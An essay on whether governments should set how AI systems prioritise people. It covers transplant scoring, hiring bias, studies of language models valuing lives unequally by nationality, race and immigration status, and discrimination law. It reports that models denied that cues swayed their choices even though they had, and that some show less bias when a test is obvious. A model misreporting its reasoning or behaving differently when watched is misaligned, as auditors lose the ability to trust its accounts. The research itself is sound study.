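# Should Governments Set the Priorities AI Systems Use When Trading Off People?

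## What does it mean for an AI to put one person before another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are involved in many decisions where people compete for the same thing or face the same danger. Hospitals use them to predict who will survive, employers to sort applications, carmakers to steer cars, and officials to get advice. An AI system puts one person before another when its output gives the first a better chance of getting a job, receiving a treatment or surviving. Sometimes a person has chosen that order of preference and written it down, but often nobody has.

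A government can give orders to either the developer or the deployer of such a system. The developer builds the model, the trained program that turns data into scores, forecasts or text. The deployer, such as a hospital or ministry, uses the model to make or support decisions.

### Four settings

The clearest example is the allocation of scarce goods. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ sharing, scores everyone waiting for a lung each time a donor lung becomes available. The patient with the most points is offered it first.

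In screening, by contrast, rejected applicants rarely learn who was chosen or why. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), by the legal scholar Keith Swisher, describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used screening software from the company Workday. All of them rejected him, sometimes by email at two in the morning.

In an emergency, nobody has time to review an AI's choice. If a driverless car cannot avoid hitting somebody, any ranking of people it follows was already in place before the trip began, which is why Germany wrote rules for such cases in advance.

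An AI system can also put one person before another when it gives advice, by framing the options that a person then chooses from. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) 1,000 emergency-room cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled "unhoused" than for the reference group, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* describes a similar pattern in ten models answering questions about bowel complaints. The odds of a recommended mental health assessment were about 50% higher for patients with low incomes, though more attention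 does not always mean better care.

### Written priorities and learned ones

A priority can be written into a public formula. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees OPTN, describes how lung transplant candidates were scored. A quarter of the points depended on expected survival over a year on the waiting list, and another quarter on expected survival over the five years after a transplant. Biological traits that make a matching donor hard to find counted for 15%. Candidates under 18 could get 20%, people who had once donated an organ got 5%, and the last 10% favored shorter and cheaper journeys for the organ.

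In November 2025 OPTN's board voted to raise the share for journeys to 15% and shrink everything else in proportion, multiplying each share by 85/90. The children's share fell from 20% to about 18.9%. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct lung transplantation at Tampa General Hospital, objected that older patients with scarred lungs would lose out, because they may need organs from farther away. They could make so exact a complaint because the weights are public. (The lung score is closer to arithmetic than to AI, though its two largest ingredients are forecasts.)

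A learned priority has no such line. Engineers train a model by feeding it past cases and letting an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records. Swisher explains that a hiring model sorts people into higher and lower scores, using things like education, commuting distance, word choice and gaps in employment, and almost never into "Black" and "White". Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* reports that Amazon trained a screening tool on ten years of résumés, and that the tool marked down applicants who had attended a women's college or played on a women's team. Nobody at Amazon had asked for that, and the company scrapped the tool.

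Language models mix the two. Developers give them written principles, but the effect of those principles depends on how training has shaped the model. Alignment means training and instructing a model to act on chosen aims and values.

### Two patients

Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment and two patients. The treatment would raise patient A's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and patient B's by 40. Under a simple rule, the hospital multiplies each patient's gain by a weight and treats the patient with the higher score.

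| Rule or model | A's score | B's score | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| A is a non-citizen, and non-citizens have a weight of 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Status hidden, and the model predicts a gain of 0.35 for A | 0.35 | 0.4 | B |

With equal weights, A goes first. If the weight of non-citizens is halved, B goes first, as happens with any weight below two-thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6). Across a thousand such pairs, treating every B instead of every A would mean about 200 fewer survivors. A weight of 0.5 also implies an exchange rate, the number of people in one group who count as much as one person in another. Here, the rate is two non-citizens to one citizen. Researchers mostly use the term for ratios that they infer by forcing a language model to choose between groups, where nobody wrote down a weight.

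Suppose A's file no longer lists citizenship. The model was still trained on old records in which non-citizens got poorer aftercare and did worse, and the file still holds details that are more common among non-citizens, such as an insurance code or a run of missed check-ups. The model predicts a gain of 0.35 for A, and B goes first again. Although no one set a weight, the effect on A is the same as a weight of about 0.58.

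The 0.35 is not necessarily a mistake. If the hospital keeps giving non-citizens poor aftercare, A may gain exactly 0.35, whereas with decent aftercare A would gain 0.6. Accuracy therefore doesn't settle which number to use, and checking accuracy later may not either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified case in which a treatment helps everybody and doctors used to give it to everybody, but a new model leads them to reserve it for patients with good forecasts. The patients who lose treatment then do worse, as the model predicted. The model therefore separates good outcomes from bad ones at least as well as before, and a hospital that monitors only this measure will conclude that the model is a success.

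*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case in which doctors stop offering a scarce form of life support to a group whose predicted survival is below a 10% cut-off. If the technology later improves enough to help that group, new records won't show it, because no one in the group will have received the treatment.

The poor aftercare in the example is an assumption, and the evidence on real transplants goes against it. Some critics of transplants for undocumented immigrants argue that deportation or lost follow-up care will waste the organ. But in *Outcomes Among Undocumented Immigrant Kidney Transplant Recipients in California*, Eguchi, Tantisattamo and colleagues (2023) compared 446 recipients and found no difference in adjusted graft loss between undocumented immigrants and US residents. *End Stage Kidney Disease in Non-citizen Patients* cites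 research in which undocumented patients had about a third less risk of losing the graft than citizens, after adjustment for age, health and other factors.

Giving people equal weight is also a moral choice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists the usual principles for allocating scarce care: maximise benefit, treat people equally, and put the worst-off first. Ranking patients by how much they would benefit from treatment follows only the first. A lottery would treat A and B equally in another sense, by giving each the same chance of treatment. If B had a 10% chance of survival without treatment and A had 35%, a rule that favours the worst-off would pick B without considering citizenship. According to research reviewed in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), human allocators also consider factors such as a patient's social role and responsibility for the illness.

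### The legal vocabulary

Legal status is a position the law gives a person, such as citizen, asylum seeker, prisoner or combatant. Social status is a person's standing in society, based on things like class, caste, occupation, wealth or homelessness. Both differ from protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids unequal treatment. US civil rights statutes variously protect race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, family status, disability, age and marital status. That list does not include wealth, homelessness or citizenship itself, so a system can rank people by status without using any of those traits.

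Disparate treatment (direct discrimination, in European terms) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which is close to what Europeans call indirect discrimination, means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men, and the employer answers that workers have to reach the shelves. The applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative, such as a step stool, would let shorter workers reach them.

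A proxy is a permitted piece of data that reveals or stands in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race. In the two-patient example, the insurance code is a proxy for citizenship. Proxies make the two kinds of discrimination harder to tell apart, and lawyers disagree about how to classify some cases. Brookings counts Amazon's tool as disparate treatment because the tool screened for signs that an applicant was a woman. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the same tool as a disparate-impact problem and doubts that it would count as intentional discrimination under the Constitution, even if an employee had noticed the pattern.

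The label now matters more in the United States. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations that December, and its Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions in June 2026 that went further in the same direction (Banks et al., 2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*). The 2025 order did not take away private plaintiffs' right to sue.

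### What a state can order, and where

A priority rule tells an AI system to favour one group of people over another. The 0.5 weight would be a priority rule if a government required it. The lung score's points for children are also a priority rule, though a much less controversial one. An equal-treatment rule forbids a system to distinguish people by a listed trait or status. American transplant policy has one of these too. In OPTN's *Ensuring Adherence to International Organ Transplantation Policy*, a letter that HRSA dates to June 2026, the network's president reminded hospitals that a candidate's citizenship or residency "must not be considered" when they allocate organs from deceased donors. The same network therefore uses both kinds of rule, and someone had to decide which differences between candidates should count.

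A neutrality rule forbids steering a model's answers towards a social or political aim. The leading example is the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order would have little effect on A and B if a hospital's scoring model ranked them, but it could matter if an official asked a chatbot whether citizenship should count.

A state can impose any of these orders at several points, starting with training, where it can restrict the data developers use or prescribe the values they train for. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, cites China's 2023 measures, which require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". This is the opposite of a neutrality rule because it requires a political aim. American proposals rarely restrict training data. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter surveyed 75 federal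 and state bills on AI discrimination from 2022 to 2024 and found such restrictions in only two.

Model instructions are standing orders in plain language that a developer or deployer places above whatever the user types. They attract regulators because anyone can read them. But Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve, so a government can control the text and still not get the behaviour it wants.

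Rules on permitted uses avoid that uncertainty by keeping AI out of all or part of a decision. A Colorado bill would have stopped landlords from setting rents by algorithm, and a Louisiana bill would have barred decisions about patients' care based on AI alone. But a ban also removes whatever the system did well.

Over 80% of the surveyed bills focus on outcomes instead, calling for tests, audits, reports or corrections based on a system's results. Meta agreed to such a correction after the US government sued it in 2022 over housing ads that its software had shown to some racial groups more than others. The company added a second algorithm to rebalance who saw the ads.

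Finally, a state can choose which AI models it buys, as the US does under Executive Order 14319. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports the order's reasoning that the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes an exception for national security systems. A developer that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore the order, but would have to obey a ban.

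More than one government may regulate the same AI system. In the United States, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption.

### Why the objections differ

People who object to a priority rule usually dispute the ranking or the state's right to make it. The rule shows who loses, so Patient A can point to the 0.5 and ask what justifies it, much as the Tampa doctors could point to the five percentage points that moved to journeys.

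Another complaint about an equal-treatment rule is that it may change nothing. If the rule forbids the hospital to use citizenship, the 0.5 disappears but the 0.35 stays. To find and correct the 0.35, somebody probably has to look at who is a non-citizen, which the rule forbids. American courts have faced this problem with race. A city threw out a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had become eligible at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued. Some people also object that such a rule can hide information a doctor or employer has good reason to want.

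The problem with neutrality rules is deciding what counts as neutral. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aims such as being harmless and honest already carry moral assumptions, many of them liberal, so no alignment is free of ideology. If that is right, an official who enforces neutrality is enforcing a political position under that name. Even someone who rejects the argument has to say who will judge which answers are slanted. A neutrality rule can also conflict with a requirement that the same model treat people equally. If a developer trains a model to stop marking down women's résumés, some people will say this removes discrimination, while others will object that it builds in a social agenda.

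## Do AI models already value people unequally?

Governments have a stronger case for setting AI models' priorities if the models already favour some people without being told to. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making language models choose between groups of people and working out what the choices implied. In the most striking result, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to value one Nigerian life as much as about 20 American ones.

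In this research, saying that a model "values" or "prefers" one outcome over another means only that the model picks the first more often, whether or not anything like caring is involved.

### How to calculate an exchange rate

Each question offers two outcomes, such as an illness sparing 10 people from Japan or 50 people from the United States. The model must say which implied state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers ask every question in both orders, usually ten times, because some models pick "A" whatever it stands for. A model that does this in both orders averages 50–50 and counts as indifferent.

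The next step is to find scores that would explain the choices. Every outcome gets a utility, a number for how highly the model ranks it. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, the method treats each utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

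where Φ converts a gap between the means, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

No set of scores could describe a model that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of such a loop was below 1%, and the scores predicted choices better in larger models. This coherence was the paper's main finding, and the exchange rates depend on it.

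At this point "10 Americans saved" and "100 Americans saved" still have separate, unrelated scores. To compare groups, the researchers fit a curve through each group's scores:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people saved, b is the score for saving one person (since ln 1 = 0), and a determines how fast the score rises with N. Because the curve is logarithmic, every doubling of N adds the same amount to the score, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The researchers dropped any group whose scores didn't follow such a curve closely.

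An exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two curves give the same score. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, while b is 0.2 for Japan and −0.95 for the United States (these values are invented). Saving one Japanese person scores 0.2. Saving N Americans scores the same when 0.5 ln(N) − 0.95 = 0.2, so ln(N) = 2.3 and N is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o between American and Japanese lives. They also report a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

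The example shows why we should interpret very large ratios carefully. The rate depends on the gap between the two values of b, divided by a. If we keep the gap at 1.15 but halve a to 0.25, the rate jumps from 10 to about 100, although the scores for one Japanese life and one American life haven't changed. So a modest difference in scores can produce an enormous exchange rate if the scores rise only slowly with the number of people. If a differs between the two groups, there is no single rate, because the ratio changes with the number of lives.

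The 20-to-1 figure is the ratio between the highest- and lowest-valued of eleven nationalities. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium, ranks Nigerians highest, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted this order. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

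### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its ranking is weak evidence about the systems people use today. In October 2025, Arctotherium, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with a similar method on models that were new at the time, and added race, sex and immigration status.

Most of the models valued white people far less than people of other races. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving a Black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued all the other racial groups almost equally, but white people only one-twentieth as much. The results were similar for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and for DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model that Arctotherium had thought might differ.

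The gaps between the sexes were smaller. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, by a ratio of about 3 to 2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than 4 to 1 in GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, valued people roughly equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium believed xAI had done this on purpose, because it fits Musk's views, and urged the company to publish its method.

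Of these tests, the one on immigration status is the closest to the subject of legal status. DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model that valued native-born Americans more than various groups of immigrants, at 4.33 times skilled immigrants and 6.5 times immigrants in general. GPT-5 valued most immigrants two to three times as highly as native-born Americans. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans and about 7,000 times as highly as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

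That last ratio is hard to take literally, because the method easily turns a slight preference into a huge number. A more informative result is that the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second to last, just above ICE agents. The two phrases describe largely the same people in the same legal position, so a model ranking people by legal status should have placed them close together. It seems instead to respond to how each phrase is used in its training text, where sympathetic writers use the first and hostile writers use the second. A rule that told this model to ignore immigration status might therefore miss the problem, since an official could change the ranking by choosing a different term.

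Overlapping training data may explain why an American and a Chinese model agree so closely on race. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and suggested this overlap as the cause. If they are right, most developers will get similar rankings unless they deliberately work to change them. Grok's result is consistent with that, but DeepSeek's result on immigration shows that shared data doesn't fully determine models' rankings.

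### What the questions measure

A critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with the researchers' released code, then changed the wording. The original question asked the model to choose between, for example, 600 Christians being saved and 500 Muslims being saved, without specifying what happened to the group it didn't pick. The new version specified that if the 600 Christians live, the 500 Muslims die, and vice versa.

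| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that spells out the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the rate between Nigerians and Americans, which falls from about 12 to 1 with the original wording to about 2 to 1 with the changed wording. Even with the original wording, the rerun's rate was well below 20 to 1. The order of the countries in the table stayed the same, which suggests that the lean is real, but its size depends mostly on how the question is worded.

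The critic's explanation is that the original question invites the model to compare two pieces of news. It is good news that a patient in Nigeria has recovered from malaria. If we hear the same about a patient in the United States, we also learn that someone there caught malaria, which may be a sign of an outbreak. A person could prefer the first piece of news while valuing both patients equally.

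The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that the malaria example doesn't carry over because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses. The second point is fair, but the reply doesn't explain why the rates shrank so much once the question stated the trade-off. That shouldn't have happened if the model had understood the question that way all along.

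The first author also made a larger concession, that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the researchers let models reason in writing before answering. The first author compared the original rates to snap judgements and the later ones to considered judgements, and argued that both are real. That is reasonable, but it changes the policy question, because a hospital that uses a model to help allocate care can easily require it to reason first, and would presumably want a written explanation anyway.

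Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the response scale instead. They showed GPT-4o pairs drawn from the same eleven countries and asked how strongly it preferred saving lives in one or the other. On a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint, its answers produced a hierarchy of countries, much as before. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time for every pair, so all eleven countries received the same score.

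Khan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias comes from the design of the test. Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method allows for indifference. It presents each pair of options in both orders, so a model with no preference could always pick "A", or pick at random, and would come out at 50–50. GPT-4o's answers did not come out at 50–50. Forced choices also arise in practice, such as when two patients need the only available donor lung and "no preference" would not decide who gets it.

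Even so, real allocation differs from both tests. The two patients will have different medical needs, which are usually a better basis for a model's choice than nationality. If they are tied, a hospital can draw lots or ask a committee. GPT-4o supported equality when it could answer neutrally but showed a preference when forced to choose, so a deployer would do well to let its system report a tie.

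Khan and colleagues also tested a more realistic use. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models to assess them. The ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions when the models had to give reasons first, and on three when they rated each letter separately instead of comparing two side by side. An employer could therefore change which kind of applicant does well by changing how it asks for the ratings, without changing the model or meaning to favour anyone.

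### What the 2026 rankings cover

The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind much of *Utility Engineering*, now publishes the *AI Values Dashboard*, which shows how more recent models rank prominent people, companies and countries. It covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and some lists also include Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The dashboard uses a simpler scoring method, called Bradley-Terry, which is also the mathematics behind chess ratings. Each country gets a strength s, and the probability that a model picks country A over country B is

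P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses, then converts each strength s to a chess-style Elo rating of 1500 + 400 × s / ln(10). If one country leads another by 400 points, the model is expected to pick it ten times for each time it picks the other. With a 100-point lead, the model is expected to pick the higher-rated country about 64% of the time.

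These ratings show how reliably the model picks one country over another. They can't be read as exchange rates because the questions contain no quantities, so a 400-point lead doesn't show how many people in one country the model would trade for a person in the other. The questions also don't concern lives. One is about which country's growing influence the model would welcome more, and the other is about which country it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could rank a stable democracy above a dictatorship on both and still treat their citizens equally in an emergency. The question that comes closest to comparing people's worth is whom the model cares about more, which is used for the list of prominent individuals.

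Two details of the method limit what a regulator can learn from the ratings. The Center for AI Safety turns off the models' extended reasoning and asks only for a brief reason before each pick, so the ratings lean towards the snap judgements that reasoning softened in the earlier work. It also discards refusals. If a model declined most comparisons between countries, its rating would be based on the few it answered and would not reflect how often it refused.

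So the dashboard brings the evidence about political sympathies up to 2026, but not the evidence about whose life comes first.

### Cues and languages

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how five families of models choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in a single trait: sex, age, wealth, handedness, or being American or Nigerian. The researchers first recorded each model's choices without a cue. Then they added a short cue in favour of one group and, separately, the same cue in favour of the other. Some cues stated a personal preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups), some mentioned a survey, and one type gave three examples of earlier choices.

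On average, a cue moved the choices by 15 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue moved them by only 1.1 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. In 44% of the cases where a model had looked neutral at first, it was easier to push towards one group than towards the other. Such a model would pass a simple equality test but could still treat people unequally once users added their own opinions.

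Some cues had the opposite of the intended effect. By default, DeepSeek saved six old people rather than five young people. It switched to saving the young in five of eight trials when given a cue in their favour, and in six of eight when given a cue in favour of the old. About 18% of the statistically significant effects in this test went in the opposite direction to the cue, and for GPT-5.2 without reasoning the share was 75%. When Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models about trials of this kind, 78% of the answers correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference, so an auditor can't find this problem by interviewing the model.

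Reasoning weakened the effect of users' stated preferences and emotional appeals, but it strengthened the effect of the three examples. Reasoning therefore may not always bring exchange rates back to 1. For example, if a hospital guides a model with a few past allocation decisions that happened to favour one group, a reasoning model may copy that pattern more faithfully than one that answers at once.

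The language of a question can also change a model's answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in eight languages on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example to protect public safety. Another model scored the answers from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). Most of the models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The largest difference was in GPT-3.5, an old model, which scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights.

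The affected group in these scenarios is always just "people", so Samway and colleagues did not test whether the models favour one group's rights over another's. Their result points to a different kind of inequality. Two officials could put the same proposal to the same model, one in English and one in Hindi, and the second would get a more permissive answer. (Machine translation may account for some of the gap, though the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found that the meaning had mostly survived.)

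The direction of such shifts doesn't follow a simple rule. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice on personal dilemmas from three recent models with survey data on values in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey responses, with the largest gap for Nigeria. But when the researchers switched to the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's stayed the same.

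These findings are compatible with a check in *Utility Engineering*, which gave GPT-4o the same choices in seven languages and found that the rankings correlated strongly. A correlation compares the order and relative spacing of the scores, so it stays high even if every score rises by the same amount in Hindi. The check also covered a general mix of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax. None of the three studies shows whether the exchange rate between, say, Nigerian and American lives is the same in Hausa as in English.

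### From answers to decisions

Models' rankings matter more if they affect more than answers to questionnaires, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that they do. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. But the museum question was obviously hypothetical. Requests from a real hospital or ministry are longer, messier and full of details that could act as cues.

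Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test of whether models' rankings also motivate them. They first had seven models rank outcomes, including saved lives by country and by religion. The rankings were as coherent as before, and the fitted scores predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. If the rankings worked as motives, a model should write better when the prize was an outcome it had ranked highly.

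The models did not write better text when offered a higher-ranked prize. Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the text written for the higher-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain instruction to try hard produced the better text in 77% of comparisons, so the tasks did leave room for improvement. Offering to save 1,000 lives had no more effect than offering no prize.

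This is good evidence against the idea that models secretly work for the groups they favour. It is weaker evidence about allocation, because if a system's job is to say which patient goes first, its preferences directly affect the outcome, whether or not it has a motive. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences seem to affect outputs that are themselves judgements about people much more than they affect ordinary work.

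The emergency-room study described earlier, which varied only the patient's social description, is even closer to real use. It doesn't depend on exchange rates, fitted curves or any theory about what models value. A government looking for evidence that AI systems may treat people unequally should give it more weight than the 20-to-1 figure.

There is a decent argument that these findings give governments a reason to act, even if the numbers are shaky. A handful of models serve many employers, hospitals and ministries, so a biased model can affect far more people than a biased clerk in one office. If the models' rankings converge, an applicant whom one system marks down can expect the same from the next. The instability of the rankings is also a problem. Two similar patients may get different advice because one doctor wrote "illegal alien" and the other "undocumented immigrant", a difference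 that no theory of fair allocation would justify.

The evidence supports only a fairly narrow response, which is to test particular systems as people use them, with the real instructions, the usual languages and the same reasoning settings, changing only the description of the person. It doesn't justify fining a developer over an exchange rate, because a clearer question can cut that rate by a factor of nearly six. It also doesn't justify a government imposing its own ranking. If a system ranks people by accident, that is a reason to remove the ranking, and a state that prefers citizens to foreigners, or the reverse, would have to justify that preference separately.

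Instructing a model to treat groups alike may also fail to remove its bias. Mazeika and colleagues had some success in changing a small model's choices by retraining it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. A written instruction is much easier, but it might backfire, as some of the cues tested by Blandfort and colleagues did. That evidence is indirect, because those cues favoured one group instead of telling the model to treat both alike. A regulator that requires such an instruction should still measure the model's choices before and after, preferably with cases that don't look like a test, since some models show less bias when the purpose is obvious.

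## What do anti-discrimination laws forbid, and what do they allow?

Anti-discrimination laws already limit how machines may rank people, because they apply to a decision whether a clerk or a program makes it. An employer that may not reject applicants for being women may not use software that does so. But most of these laws protect people much better from discrimination based on race, sex or disability than from discrimination based on legal or social status, and some laws require officials to treat people differently because of their status.

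### Which traits the laws protect

Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, forbids discrimination on any ground such as race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, property, birth or other status. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar list that adds disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features (quoted in full by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*). Both lists begin with "such as", which allows a court to protect a trait that isn't listed.

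Anti-discrimination laws in Britain and the United States protect only the characteristics they list. The UK Equality Act 2010 lists nine: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* sets out the American lists, which vary by field. Employment law (Title VII) covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Housing law adds family status to that list, and credit law adds marital status and age. The law on organisations that receive federal money (Title VI) covers only race, colour and national origin. Separate statutes protect disabled people.

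| Trait | UN Covenant, Article 26 | EU Charter, Article 21 | UK Equality Act | Main US federal statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Disability | "Other status" | Listed | Listed | Listed in separate statutes |
| Nationality | "Other status" | Separate clause, mainly for EU citizens | Part of race | Mostly no, but some protection in hiring |
| Immigration status | Possibly "other status" | Possibly, as the list is open | No | Mostly no, but some protection in hiring |
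| Criminal record | Possibly "other status" | Possibly, as the list is open | No | No, except through disparate impact |
| Caste | Social origin or birth | Social origin or birth | Not listed, but may count as ethnic origin | Not listed, and unsettled |
| Class | Social origin or property | Social origin or property | No | No |
| Occupation | Possibly "other status" | Possibly, as the list is open | No | No |

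The entries for nationality differ because courts have read similar words differently. In 1989 the UN committee that oversees the Covenant considered a complaint by 743 retired Senegalese soldiers of the French army, who got smaller pensions than French veterans. The committee treated nationality as an "other status" and found discrimination, because both groups had earned their pensions through the same service.

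The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1973, in the case of a Texas clothing factory that refused to hire a Mexican citizen. The court held that "national origin" means the country a person or their ancestors came from, so Title VII doesn't cover citizenship. Most of the factory's workers were of Mexican descent, which helped the employer's case. A 1986 statute partly filled the gap by barring employers from rejecting citizens and some immigrants, such as refugees, over their citizenship status.

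British law forbids discrimination based on nationality, but in 2016 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to immigration status. Two Nigerian domestic workers had suffered serious abuse from employers who took advantage of their insecure visas. The court held that the employers had mistreated them because they were vulnerable migrants, and that many foreigners in Britain aren't vulnerable in that way. An employer whose hiring model marked down everyone on a temporary visa might therefore avoid a claim of direct discrimination in Britain, but would probably still face a claim of indirect discrimination, since such a rule affects some nationalities much more than others.

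The open lists help less than the table suggests, because the Covenant and the Charter mainly bind governments. A job applicant in Europe usually relies instead on EU directives, each of which covers particular traits in particular fields. Herbosch lists one directive on racial or ethnic origin, another on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and others on sex. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused to add obesity to the employment directive's list, although obesity can sometimes count as a disability.

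AI widens the gaps in closed lists. Herbosch points out that a model's statistical patterns can disadvantage groups that match no protected category. Suppose a model learned to mark down people who fill in application forms late at night. They would have no claim unless they were disproportionately women, say, or members of one ethnic group.

### Bringing a claim against a machine's decision

Suppose a tool that ranks résumés favours men. Under European law, a rejected woman has to show facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. She doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it. Herbosch thinks shifting the burden of proof only partly solves the problem, because it is hard to establish whether or how an opaque system used a protected trait.

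If the discrimination is indirect, the employer can defend using the hiring tool as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Selecting the best candidate may well be such an aim, so the question becomes whether the employer could have avoided the discriminatory effect, for example by using less biased training data or by making the tool predict something closer to the job itself.

American disparate-impact law follows similar steps, but *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports a worry that AI will make the employer's defence too easy. Because a proxy helps predict whatever the employer asked the tool to predict, the employer can nearly always show that the proxy serves a business need.

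A case that Brookings describes suggests how a court could test that defence. Hospitals used an algorithm from the company Optum to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the tool understated their needs. It might have predicted costs perfectly without meeting the hospitals' business need, which was to find sick people.

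Developers may also be liable. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed Derek Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

### Europe's ban on social scoring

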